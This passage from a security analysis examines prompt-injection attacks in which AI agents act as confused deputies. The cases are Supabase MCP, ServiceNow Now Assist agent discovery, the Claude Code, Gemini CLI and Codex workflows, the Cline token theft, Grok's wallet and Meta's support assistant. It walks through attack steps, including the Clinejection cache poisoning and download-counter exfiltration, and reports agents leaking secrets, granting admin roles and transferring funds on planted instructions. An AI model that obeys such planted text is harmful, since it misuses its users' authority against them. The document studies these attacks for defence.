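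The complaint is about General Analysis's conduct, and gregnr did not dispute the finding. Supabase had made several changes a few weeks earlier, including recommending read-only access in its documentation and wrapping query results in warnings against following instructions inside them. Gregnr called these changes mitigations and wrote that any database with private data remained at risk. Earlier notice might have let Supabase make them before the attack became public, but it would not have led to a complete fix, for the same reason GitHub could not patch its server to recognise an injected request.

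In September 2025 Supabase wrote that there had been no reported incident of a customer suffering a data leak through MCP. That statement covers only leaks that somebody noticed and reported. A leak like this one would be easy to miss because the queries come from the developer's own agent with valid credentials and, as Tansive notes, the attacker could delete the message after copying the keys.

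### Supabase's advice on production data

In September 2025, Supabase mainly recommended that developers never connect an agent directly to production data, the live data of an application's real users. It advised them to give the agent a development database, a test copy, or data with the sensitive values disguised.

Giving the agent a disguised copy of the support database would have defeated the attack even if the agent had obeyed the planted message. The copy's integration_tokens table would have contained fake keys. The agent would also have written its reply into the copy, so the attacker would not have seen it in the live application.

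But Supabase admitted that many of its customers don't work this way. *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* recounts that its author at first wanted to argue with General Analysis's setup, then realised that it reflected "the new reality". Vibe coders, who build software mostly by telling an AI what they want, don't set up separate databases for testing and for real users, and "they are developing on production databases". Supabase wrote that no security team would approve such a configuration, but that people who build and launch an application alone have no security team. A commenter on Hacker News called connecting Cursor to a production database "an insane thing to do".

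The advice to "never connect to production" also rules out using the agent for the task in the demonstration. A developer who wants to see the latest support tickets needs the live database, because a test copy doesn't contain them.

Supabase's documentation has since moved towards accepting that developers will connect agents to production databases. In spring 2026 it still told developers "Don't connect to production" and described its MCP server as designed only for development and testing. *Supabase MCP Server*, an autumn 2026 copy of the documentation on the cloud service of the social media company Snap, changes the heading to "Protect production data" and allows a connection when a task requires production evidence. The developer should then limit the agent to one project, read-only access, the necessary tools, and the narrowest query that can answer the question. Agents that monitor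 a database unattended should also have read-only access, and should stop and report a recommendation instead of writing anything.

Both versions include an example very close to General Analysis's attack. In it, a customer submits a ticket with instructions for the agent to select everything from a sensitive table and insert it as a reply, and someone with sufficient permissions then opens the ticket through Cursor. Willison had urged Supabase in 2025 to be much more explicit about this danger.

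### What the server offers now

At the time of the demonstration, developers ran Supabase's MCP server on their own machines. In its September reply, Supabase stressed that it had never offered a hosted version. It launched one on 3 October, less than three weeks later (Supabase, 2025). A developer now gives an AI application a web address and approves the connection by signing in through a browser.

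Options added to that address control what the agent can do. Supabase recommends restricting the agent, but the address without any options leaves it with broad access:

| Setting | With no options in the address | Supabase's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to the database | Allowed | Turn on read-only mode |
| Projects the agent can reach | All of them | Choose one |
| Groups of tools | All except file storage | Enable only those needed |

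The word "default" can therefore be confusing. In 2025 Willison quoted Supabase's documentation as offering a configuration that was read-only and limited to one project "by default", but this described the text that Supabase suggested developers copy. The server itself allows writing unless the developer turns it off. Supabase now promises that its dashboard and documentation will fill in the recommended settings. In the copy hosted by Snap, however, the address shown before a developer makes any choices lists groups of tools but sets neither read-only mode nor a project, with a note that all projects will be accessible. A developer has to check the address itself to know what the agent can do.

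The server can also ask for confirmation before it runs SQL it classifies as destructive, if the AI application supports such requests. General Analysis's attack would probably not have triggered this check, because it read one table and added a row to another without deleting or overwriting anything. Developers can turn the check off, and Supabase says it may miss some operations. The check is separate from the approval that most AI applications request before each tool call.

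In September 2025 Supabase promised access tokens with finer permissions, which it now offers, according to Supabase's *Management API*. An older "classic" token carries all the privileges of the developer's account, while a scoped token gives access only to the organisations, projects and permissions that the developer selects. However, developers who register their own OAuth application for the server, as some AI clients require, must still grant it write access to every available scope.

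Supabase also offers a separate MCP server for an application's users. It works through PostgREST, the web interface to the database, and Supabase's September plans described it as a way to use a developer's existing permissions and row-level policies. The same plans included a "production mode" that would restrict riskier behaviour in projects with real customer data, but the options listed for the MCP server do not include such a mode.

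In August, *Enterprise-managed auth for the Supabase MCP server* (Kilic and gregnr, 2026) announced the most recent addition, which lets administrators at large companies centrally grant and revoke employees' access to Supabase through Claude. Each employee's connection stays within that person's existing permissions. A company can therefore decide which developers may connect an agent, but if an approved developer can read integration_tokens, so can the agent when it opens a customer's ticket.

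## How did one ServiceNow agent recruit another to carry out an attacker's instructions?

In November 2025 Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, a business-software security company, described an attack on Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. Companies use ServiceNow to run services such as IT help desks, where employees report problems in tickets, which ServiceNow calls incidents. As in the Supabase attack, someone with few rights wrote instructions in a ticket, and an agent working for someone with many rights followed them. But the agent that read the ticket lacked some of the tools it needed, so a second agent did part of the work.

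AppOmni calls the technique second-order prompt injection. One user stores the instructions in a record, and they take effect when another user's agent reads it. "Second-order" refers to this delay, not to the second agent. The GitHub issue and the Supabase ticket would also fit the definition, but Costello added a step in which one agent recruits another.

### How the agents find each other

Now Assist agents can call on each other during a task even if nobody has placed them together in a workflow. AppOmni calls this agent discovery and attributes it to two background components. The AiA ReAct Engine manages the flow of information and delegates tasks to agents. When the engine needs an agent, the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* describes the Orchestrator more loosely, as a central manager that agents ask for help when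 they run into difficulties.

Discovery depended on three conditions, and the default settings met all of them:

- **The model supports discovery.** Customers could choose ServiceNow's own Now LLM or a model from Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosting service for OpenAI models. Both supported it.
- **The agents belong to the same team.** Agents deployed to the same chat assistant, such as the standard Virtual Agent, joined one team automatically.
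- **The agents are discoverable.** An agent received this label when someone published it.

Costello writes that people often group agents into a team without realising it, and ServiceNow's documentation makes this plausible. *Select channels and status for an AI agent* tells administrators that they must select the chat assistants that can invoke an agent. Under the defaults Costello describes, this choice also determined which other agents could call it, although it sounds like a decision about where people can use the agent. *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* says that an assistant invokes a "Discoverable" agent when the agent matches something the user has said. An administrator reading this would have little reason to expect that a sentence in a stranger's ticket could also invoke the agent.

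### The two tickets

Costello deployed several agents to a chat channel that only an administrator could use. Two of them, both supplied with the product, matter here.

One was the "Categorize ITSM incident" agent (ITSM stands for IT service management), which AppOmni describes as reading and summarising tickets. ServiceNow's *Example AI agent*, a later page that offers this agent's instructions as a model for customers, describes a slightly broader role. The agent fetches an incident, picks a category, a subcategory and the piece of equipment concerned, shows its recommendation to the user, and writes those three values into the record. The instructions also tell it never to ask the user for input.

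The other was the Record Management agent, which could read, create and update records in any table derived from ServiceNow's general task table, including the table of incidents.

Costello also set up a low-privileged user who could create tickets but not read other people's. ServiceNow's access control lists (ACLs), which set who can open which records, blocked this user from opening ticket INC0000001. Costello then used this account to create ticket INC0000002 and put the attack instructions in its description field.

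According to the text in the ticket, any agent reading it could complete its task only by reading the description of INC0000001 and copying it into the description of INC0000002. The agent could then continue with its original task. The instructions also allowed an agent that couldn't do this itself to look for other agents that could.

When the administrator set the first agent to work on INC0000002, the attack succeeded. AppOmni's account of discovery and ServiceNow's description of the agents suggest the following sequence:

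1. The categorising agent fetched INC0000002, and the planted instructions came with it.
2. The agent treated the copying as a condition of its own task. It had no tool for rewriting a description, so it needed help.
3. The ReAct engine sought an agent for the job, and the Orchestrator found the record-management agent, which was discoverable and on the same team.
4. The record-management agent read the description of INC0000001 and wrote it into INC0000002.

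The low-privileged user owned INC0000002, so they could open it and read the sensitive text. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests.

This attacker needed to know less than the one in the Supabase case, who named both the developer's editor and the secret table. Costello's message had to contain a ticket number, but ticket numbers are sequential and easy to guess. It didn't have to name the second agent or any of its tools, because the Orchestrator finds a suitable agent. The message also let the first agent finish its original task, so the administrator may have received an ordinary-looking category recommendation.

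By the test in the first section, the confused deputy was whichever agent read INC0000001. The administrator could read that ticket, but the author of INC0000002 could not, and that author's text caused the agent to read it. In the sequence above, this was the record-management agent. It may never have seen the attacker's ticket in its original form, only a task from another part of the same system, working for the same administrator. Agent discovery adds another handover at which information about who is behind a request can be lost, which is the problem *ACLs Don't* described.

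### An admin role and outgoing email

Costello reports that more complex prompts tricked an agent into giving the malicious user new roles, which are sets of permissions in ServiceNow. These included admin, the most powerful role. On a system set up to send email, Costello also had agents email information out of the company.

AppOmni does not give the prompts for these variants or name the agents that carried them out. It describes the record-management agent as working on tasks such as incidents, and a user's roles are not tasks, so the first variant probably needed an agent with a different tool. Costello's general rule is that the possible damage depends on the tools of all the agents in the team.

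Granting the attacker the admin role is worse than copying a ticket, which gives them only one piece of text. The role enlarges P(attacker), the set of actions that the attacker may take. The agent is a confused deputy only once, when it grants the role. After that, the attacker can sign in and read any ticket without an agent or a planted message, and the access lists will allow it.

### Did a weak agent recruit a strong one?

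TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* summarises the finding as malicious low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones to steal data. AppOmni's article encourages this reading, since its conclusion warns about handing tasks from "low-privileged agents to more powerful ones". But the body of the same article states that Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the user who started the interaction, unless somebody configures them otherwise. Costello's example mentions no such configuration, and the administrator started the interaction, so both agents had the administrator's rights:

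| | Whose rights applied | Did those rights cover INC0000001? | Could it rewrite a ticket's description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The low-privileged user's | No | Only in tickets that user could write to |
| Categorising agent | The administrator's | Yes | No, it lacked the tool |
| Record-management agent | The administrator's | Yes | Yes |

The agents had different tools, but the gap in privilege was between the attacker and the administrator. The categorising agent had a tool for fetching incidents, so it might have been able to read INC0000001 by itself.

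Let *T*₁ and *T*₂ be the sets of actions that the two agents' tools can perform. Without discovery, someone who controls the first agent can use it for the actions in

*T*₁ ∩ P(admin).

With discovery, the set grows to

(*T*₁ ∪ *T*₂) ∩ P(admin).

P(admin) is the same in both expressions, so recruiting the second agent gave the attacker more ways to use the administrator's authority but no additional authority. If the low-privileged user had started the conversation, P(attacker) would have replaced P(admin), and the attempt to read INC0000001 would have failed regardless of how many agents took part.

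The distinction matters to defenders because a check at the handover between agents can stop a weak agent from requesting work it has no right to request, but would not have stopped this attack. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes such a check. When one component calls another, the platform compares the second component's access list with the identity the first is running under. In Costello's example that identity was the administrator's, so the check would have passed. Comparing the two agents would not have revealed the attacker, who appeared only as the author of a ticket.

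The risk an agent poses also depends on the other agents on its team, which may grow whenever somebody publishes another agent to the same assistant. A reviewer might approve the categorising agent because it can only read tickets and set three fields, overlooking the more powerful agents it could recruit. AppOmni recommends dividing agents into small teams for this reason. The user's privileges matter too, since the same ticket does more damage when an administrator opens it than when a junior employee does.

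TechRadar gives the example of a low-privileged "Workflow Triage Agent" that asks a higher-privileged "Data Retrieval Agent" for a full export of a case, which is then sent to an outside address. This example does not come from AppOmni's article, and Costello did not report testing anything like it. The three discovery settings were defaults, but somebody had to deploy both agents to the same assistant, so TechRadar is only partly right that the attack requires the platform's default setup. Costello writes that the attacks succeed only when the agents' tools run without a person's approval. ServiceNow's August 2026 page *Record management AI agent* describes an agent that updates records only after the user approves.

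### Agents with an identity of their own

TechRadar's description could fit a different configuration. ServiceNow lets an administrator choose the identity each agent runs under. With the default, "dynamic user", the agent takes on the identity of whoever or whatever invoked it. With the alternative, "AI user", the agent runs under a separate account with fixed roles. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee who introduced these options in a post for customers, recommends an AI user when an agent needs more permissions than the invoking user has, or different ones.

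If a junior employee's agent recruited a record-management agent that ran as an AI user with access to every incident, the privilege gap would lie between the two agents, as in TechRadar's version. An attacker might not need an administrator to open the ticket. If the access list let the attacker talk to the record-management agent directly, they could try asking it for INC0000001.

An agent like this resembles Hardy's compiler, which had its own license, more closely than the agents in Costello's example do. ServiceNow also offers AI users for much the same reason Tymshare granted that license. A task that would fail under the invoking user's rights can succeed under the AI user's.

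The access list is then the main barrier, but it controls only who may invoke the agent. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* warns that people often mistake these lists for limits on what an agent does once it is running.

### ServiceNow's position

Costello reported the findings to ServiceNow's security team, which replied that the behaviour was intended and updated the documentation. According to The Hacker News, the documentation now describes the risks of these configurations more clearly. Costello agreed with ServiceNow, telling the site that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior", but found it alarming for that reason. TechRadar reports that ServiceNow also said it would not make any changes, but the Hacker News article it cites for this contains no such statement.

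The reply supports Costello's account of the mechanism, because ServiceNow confirmed that its agents are supposed to find each other and share work this way. It doesn't show how reliably the attack works, and AppOmni doesn't report a success rate or specify which model the agents used. AppOmni also had a commercial interest in the finding. On 19 November AppOmni (2025) launched AgentGuard, a product that monitors Now Assist agents for such attacks, and Costello's article repeatedly recommends it.

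"Intended" reasonably describes the individual behaviors, because ServiceNow meant agents to delegate tasks and to act with their user's rights. But it presumably did not mean to let someone who can only create tickets decide what an administrator's agents do.

ServiceNow is in a better position to fix the problem than GitHub was, because it runs the agents, the Orchestrator and the ticket database, whereas GitHub supplied only the server. ServiceNow can look up which account created INC0000002 and whether that account may read INC0000001, which it needs to know to compare P(user) with P(author). The platform would have to pass the author's identity from one agent to the next and set a rule for tickets with several contributors. These changes would be substantial, but ServiceNow could make them without another company's cooperation.

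Costello also found a more conventional flaw in ServiceNow, a broken authentication check that is separate from agent discovery. Costello describes it in *BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420)*.

### What ServiceNow has changed

ServiceNow has added several controls over its agents, though some may have been in preparation before AppOmni published. The *Now Assist AI agents release notes* list them for Zurich, the platform's 2025 version. The first patch introduced the choice between dynamic users and AI users, along with access lists for individual agents. The tenth changed the default for those lists on newly activated systems from allowing access to denying it. Neither change would have stopped Costello's attack, because the administrator was entitled to use both agents.

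The fourth patch added role masking, which is more relevant. An administrator gives an agent a list of approved roles, and the agent runs with only those that are also among the user's own roles. If *R* is the set of the user's roles and *M* is the approved list, the agent gets

*R* ∩ *M*.

When a workflow, an agent and a skill (a smaller AI function that an agent can call) each have a list, the platform applies the lists in turn, and each can only remove roles. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*, masking does not apply to agents that run as AI users, which keep every role assigned to them.

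If an administrator has the roles admin, itil (ServiceNow's general role for IT staff) and one for personnel records, but the record-management agent's list contains only itil, the agent runs with itil alone. An attacker who uses a ticket to tell it to grant somebody the admin role would fail, because the agent lacks the permission. But IT staff need to read and edit incidents, so the agent could probably still copy INC0000001 into INC0000002. ServiceNow's page on the record-management agent lists itil among the agent's data access roles. Masking would therefore limit Costello's worst variant more than the basic example.

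The effect depends on someone setting up the list. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*, updated in November 2026, states that without masking an agent inherits all the roles in the user's session. The same page recommends masking to limit the damage from "any prompt-driven error or misuse", which acknowledges the danger more plainly than calling the behaviour intended does.

The tenth patch also added a "kill switch" for runaway agents, mainly to prevent customers from using up their paid allowance. It checks for agents that the same records trigger repeatedly, and by default it only issues a warning, according to ServiceNow. An attack that copies a ticket in a single run would not set it off.

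The Zurich release notes list no change to the automatic grouping of agents or to the "discoverable" default. ServiceNow has instead expanded cooperation between agents: the fourth patch gave the Orchestrator a new prompt with a mode called Route, for when an agent needs another agent's help partway through a task. ServiceNow has since renamed the product ServiceNow Otto (ServiceNow, *Changes to Brazil features and products*, 2026).

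ServiceNow is more cautious about agents from other companies. The setting that lets them use the record-management agent is off by default.

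## Were these thefts or demonstrations, and how far do they generalise?

The GitHub, Supabase and ServiceNow attacks were demonstrations. Security researchers planted the instructions and ran the agents on test accounts and invented data. Nobody has named a victim of any of the three attacks. But in 2026, outsiders used the same kind of trick against real organisations' agents, most clearly at the company behind the coding agent Cline.

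### The three cases as evidence

| | GitHub | Supabase | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | Invariant Labs | General Analysis | Aaron Costello of AppOmni |
| Whose data | A demo account | A made-up support business | A test setup with Costello's own agents and users |
| Which settings were defaults | Claude Desktop asked for confirmation by default; users chose how much a token covered | The MCP server's settings, by Supabase's account | The three discovery settings |
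| Attempts or success rate | Not reported; one run published | None in the accounts by Willison and Supabase | Not reported |
| Repeated by others | Similar leaks from other agents in 2026 | Tansive replayed it; Weights & Biases rebuilt it with a file | ServiceNow confirmed how its agents behave, not the attack itself |
| CVE | None in Invariant's post | None in either account | None in AppOmni's article |
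| Known victim | None reported | None reported as of September 2025 | None reported |

The GitHub case is the best documented because Invariant published a full trace of the agent's tool calls. AppOmni gives only the approximate wording of its planted ticket.

The lack of CVEs is weak evidence about how serious the attacks are, because Invariant found no flaw in GitHub's code to catalogue and ServiceNow regarded its agents' behaviour as intended.

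### The finders' products

All three finders work in AI security. Invariant Labs recommends its own products, Guardrails and MCP-scan, as defences and invites readers to join an early-access programme. SecurityBrief US cited the ServiceNow research when it reported the launch of AppOmni's AgentGuard. Tansive replayed the Supabase attack to show its own tool blocking it.

This is a reason to discount their claims about the scale of the problem and competing remedies. Invariant writes that many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss its attack, but it doesn't name them or give a count. Its claim about every agent that uses GitHub's server rests on experiments with one app and one model.

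The commercial interest is a poor reason to doubt that the attacks worked, because companies with an interest in denying it have conceded the main points. GitHub described tool calls that carry secrets as "a common exfiltration path", Supabase's engineer implied that the published attacks had worked, and ServiceNow confirmed the agent behaviour that Costello exploited.

### What one successful run proves

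A successful run proves that a stranger's text can lead to a leak with that model, those tools and those permissions, and that nothing else in the system is certain to stop it.

It doesn't show how often the attack works. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. A researcher who makes *n* attempts will see at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 2% and *n* is 50, this comes to about 64%, so a planted message that fails 49 times out of 50 would still probably give the researcher a run to publish. Even if Invariant's published run was its only attempt, that one success rules out only success rates below 5%, at the 95% confidence level.

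Researchers also refine their wording through trial and error. The Hacker News (2026) describes how RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, disguised an issue as an error message and revised it until Claude ran the commands inside. A success rate for the final text would be a poor guide to how well the first draft worked. But attackers can also copy a public project, practise on the copy with their own account, and use only the final version on the real target.

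Demonstrations don't show how often criminals use such attacks. That depends on how many people plant instructions and how many agents with useful permissions read them. Counting entries in incident databases doesn't show this either, since the AI Incident Database lists Invariant Labs' demonstration as a report. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks, which indicates interest but not how many people they have robbed.

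### The same pattern in other products

There is stronger evidence that the problem is general than there is about how often it occurs, because researchers kept finding it in products from unrelated companies. In a July 2025 Hacker News discussion of the Supabase attack, Tramlines reported a similar exploit in the official MCP server of Neon, another database host, and linked to its report on Heroku, an application host. In both cases, a developer's own access to the hosting service was at risk of misuse. In August 2025, Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack through Jira, a system for tracking work. A planted ticket made Cursor's agent look for secrets in the files its user could open and send any it found to the attacker.

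Zenity later found a more damaging version on Amazon's platform for business agents. According to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), an injected prompt made an agent reveal its own temporary Amazon credentials. The default role behind those credentials allowed whoever held them to read, change and delete every other agent in the same account and region. The attacker obtained the credentials, as in conventional credential theft, whereas in the three cases from 2025 they stayed with the agent.

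### Claude Code, Gemini CLI and build secrets

Many of the 2026 findings concern GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, called workflows, on temporary machines. Software teams use it to test and publish code, and some now have an agent in the workflow that reads incoming issues. Besides the code, such a machine may hold credentials often called build secrets: GitHub's own token for the job, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages, and keys for other companies' services (Microsoft, 2026).

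RyotaK attacked the official action for running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in these workflows. The action was supposed to screen out strangers, but it accepted any account whose name ended in "[bot]", and anyone can register a GitHub app with such a name. GMO Flatt Security used the issue-sorting workflow in Anthropic's own Claude Code repository as its example. The planted commands targeted the file where Linux keeps a running program's environment variables, including its secrets.

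At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented related attacks on coding agents from three companies. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged took build secrets from the vendors' own repositories, using the agents' default configurations. News reports connected the work to two CVEs. Both are real, but their official descriptions are narrower than the claim that an attacker could steal build secrets through a GitHub issue.

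OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rates the Claude Code flaw as medium severity, at 6.0 out of 10. Claude Code could fetch any page on huggingface.co, a site for sharing AI models, without asking permission. The site counts downloads, so an attacker could create files there and extract data by watching which counters rose. For instance, one file might stand for "the third character is k", and an injected agent would download it if that was true of the secret. The record confirms that files and environment variables could leak this way, but doesn't mention GitHub issues. The attacker still needed a way to get the agent to read their text. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

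Google's advisory for its command-line agent, Gemini CLI, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), describes two problems and gives them the maximum severity of 10.0. In automated workflows, older versions trusted any configuration files in the project folder, so a stranger could submit a pull request containing a malicious one. Separately, a mode called "yolo" ignored detailed limits on shell commands. A team might think it had allowed only echo, a harmless command that prints text, when the agent could run anything.

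Only the yolo problem requires an injected agent. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) describes the other problem, in which a crafted configuration file runs the attacker's code before the agent's sandbox (an isolated area meant to contain damage) has started. This flaw is serious, but it is weak evidence about confused deputies because the attacker doesn't have to persuade a model of anything.

The attack on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was more like AppOmni's. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* explains that one run of the agent copied text from an issue into AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for agents, and a second run then treated the file as authoritative. PointGuard, which also sells AI security products, found no confirmation of widespread exploitation when the flaws became public.

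### The attack on Cline

The best-documented attack on a real organisation began with the title of a GitHub issue. In December 2025 Cline's maintainers added a workflow that used Claude to sort new issues in their repository. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that any GitHub user could open an issue and that Claude could run shell commands while analysing it.

Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, worked out how an attacker could get from there to the tokens Cline used to publish its software:

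1. The issue's title tells Claude to install a helper package before it continues.
2. The installation runs the attacker's script, which Claude has no chance to inspect.
3. The script fills the repository's cache, a store of files that workflows reuse, with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub then removes the genuine entries, and the script puts poisoned ones in their place.
4. The nightly release workflow loads the poisoned files, which send its publishing tokens to the attacker.

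Khan tested the first two steps on a copy of the repository. Claude ran the planted command in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many attempts there were. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, released about half a year after the one Invariant tested.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, sent several reminders, and published it on 9 February after getting no useful reply. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It also tried to replace its publishing tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm, a public library of software packages. On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, without asking for it. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads,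 but the number of machines may be lower because one machine can download a package repeatedly.

Cline confirmed the vulnerable workflow, the compromised token and the unauthorised release, but the evidence linking them comes from other sources. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account called glthub-actions, with a lower-case L in place of the first "i", had opened it in Cline's repository on 28 January. The title contained an instruction for Claude to install a package from the attacker's copy of the code. The account closed the issue five minutes later and renamed it "user error". Over the following days, Khan saw failures in the nightly workflow that looked like the effects of Khan's own public cache-poisoning tool.

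Together these make it very likely that the injection led to the stolen token. They don't quite prove it, because the attacker deleted the script the package would have run, and Khan wasn't certain that the issue-sorting workflow was the way in.

Bargury concludes that the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a point. A day earlier, the same account had probed a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic, and the altered release contained no malware. The attacker had apparently found the method in Khan's public test repository. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), also considered the overall impact low. But even if the attacker meant it as a demonstration, it involved a stolen token and thousands of downloads by people who had not agreed to take part.

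If Claude ran the command in the issue's title, it was a confused deputy, because the issue's author, unlike Cline's maintainers, could not run commands on that machine. In the later, more conventional steps, the attacker took a token from a different workflow and used it directly, so the harm to Cline's users came from a stolen credential.

### Grok's wallet and Instagram's password resets

On 4 May 2026, an attacker stole cryptocurrency worth around $174,000 without needing to take a credential. Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions in response to posts on X, automatically creates a wallet for each account that interacts with it, and it had created one for the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that someone sent Grok a message in Morse code. Grok apparently translated it in a public reply that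 tagged Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker three billion units of a currency called DRB.

Bankr confirmed the cause, writing that a prompt injection "got grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr", as quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The details of the message are less certain, because the attacker's account disappeared within minutes and CryptoSlate couldn't examine the original post. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) classifies the event as an incident with real harm, but its summary is AI-generated and adds little independent support. Most of the money came back, according to *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok*, a summary of CryptoSlate's coverage.

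The Morse code incident fits the test for a confused deputy well. The wallet's owner could transfer the money and the attacker could not, but the attacker's message caused the transfer. Unlike in the 2025 demonstrations, the attacker wrote to Grok directly, and nobody had asked an agent to read a ticket or an issue. The wallet also belonged to the chatbot's account rather than to a person the chatbot was helping.

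Krebs on Security (2026) reported a larger incident that spring, again without planted text. Attackers asked Meta's AI support assistant to add a new email address to other people's Instagram accounts, and it did, which let them reset the passwords. They briefly defaced the Obama White House account, among others. All About Cookies' *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password. Here's What to Do* puts the total at 20,225 accounts between 17 April and 31 May. The attackers exploited Meta's own power to change its customers' accounts, so the victims didn't have to be using an AI agent themselves.

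## Do the cases show tool misuse, privilege abuse or both?

Security teams often sort attacks on agents using the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) published on 9 December 2025. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for its top ten list of web-security risks. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners worked on the agentic list. Each category has a code beginning with ASI, for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative.

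The GitHub, Supabase and ServiceNow attacks all fit OWASP's category ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation. They fit ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, only on a broad reading, and OWASP's material is inconsistent about whether to read that category so broadly.

### The three relevant categories

ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, covers attacks that redirect what an agent is trying to do. Microsoft says attackers usually do this through injected instructions or poisoned content. ASI01 applies to all three attacks because each began with a planted instruction. What the agent did next is harder to classify.

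ASI02 covers cases in which an agent "operates within its authorized privileges" but uses a legitimate tool "in an unsafe or unintended way". Chris Hughes, a member of the OWASP list's review board, quotes this definition in Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. OWASP's examples are deleting valuable data, calling costly services too often, and exfiltrating information. Hughes also lists patterns that OWASP places in this category, including tools with more privileges than they need, unchecked input passed to a tool, and "external data tool poisoning".

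The last of these comes closest to the three cases. Mukherjee and Goodman's early draft of the category, in *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md*, explains it as an agent consuming malicious or misleading third-party content, such as an email or a file, that steers the agent into unsafe tool actions. A planted issue or support ticket is content of this kind.

ASI03 covers attacks that exploit trust and delegation to escalate access and get around controls. According to Hughes, attackers do this by manipulating delegation chains, role inheritance, control flows and the agent's context. Velida explains in *Preventing Identity and Privilege Abuse in AI Agents* that "identity" here includes both the agent's defined persona and any authentication material that represents it, such as a token.

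PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* lists five common patterns:

- **Un-scoped privilege inheritance.** A manager agent with high privileges hands a worker agent all of its access, although the worker has a narrow job.
- **Memory-based privilege retention.** An agent keeps credentials or session data, and a later session misuses them.
- **Cross-agent trust exploitation.** An agent with low privileges relays valid-looking instructions to one with high privileges. OWASP attaches the term "confused deputy" to this pattern.
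- **Time of check to time of use.** The system checks permission at the start of a workflow, but the permission no longer holds when the agent acts.
- **Synthetic identity injection.** An attacker registers a fake agent under a trustworthy name, such as "Admin Helper".

None of the five patterns matches any of the three cases exactly. The GitHub and Supabase attacks each involved one agent, which had its access from the start. The ServiceNow attack involved two agents, but both had the administrator's rights. The patterns are only examples, though, and the definition is broader.

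The two categories also have a common origin in Excessive Agency, an entry in the 2025 edition of OWASP's older, separate list for language-model applications. PointGuard AI describes ASI03 as the agentic evolution of that entry, and Fidelis Security, another security company, reports that OWASP presents ASI02 as an evolution of it too. OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the language-model list in September.

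### Whose privileges?

Under the first section's test, an exploit is a confused deputy if the user may take the action and the attacker who planted the text may not. The first condition resembles the definition of ASI02, because the agent stays within the privileges that its user gave it. The second resembles the "escalate access" part of ASI03, because the attacker obtains something that their own rights don't cover. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whose access ASI03 covers. If it covers the attacker's, every confused deputy fits both categories. If ASI03 requires the agent itself to end up with more access than anyone meant to give it, many confused deputies fit only ASI02.

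In the Supabase case, the customer's access grew but the agent's did not, so whether this counts as an escalation depends on whose access is being measured.

The word "unauthorized" is ambiguous in the same way. AppOmni says its attack made ServiceNow's agents execute "unauthorized actions", but the administrator had authority for those actions and only the person who wrote the ticket lacked it.

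### The argument over the draft

OWASP's contributors discussed this border while they were writing the list. Mukherjee and Goodman's draft of ASI02 included a pattern called "Cross-Agent Confused Deputy", in which one agent convinces another to carry out privileged tasks. A reviewer commented that this felt more like an identity problem and suggested ASI03. One reply answered that the pattern was less about escalating privileges than about selecting the wrong permissions in the first place. Another, apparently from one of the drafters, proposed a rule:

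- If agent A acts as somebody else, for instance with a fake token or a forged signature, the case is an identity problem.
- If agent A merely persuades agent B to do something that B already has permission to do, the case is tool misuse.
- If both happen, use both labels, and make identity the primary cause if the spoofing enabled the misuse.

This rule is easy to apply. It depends on the attacker's method and ignores what the attacker could have done alone. Applied to the three cases, with the author of the planted text in place of agent A, it makes all of them tool misuse, since nobody forged a token or pretended to be the user. (The Supabase message did call itself "IMPORTANT Instructions", but a bossy heading isn't a false identity.)

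The published list departs from the rule and seems to reflect the reviewer's view. Hughes and PointGuard AI both place the cross-agent confused deputy under ASI03, although their descriptions of the pattern don't require a forged identity.

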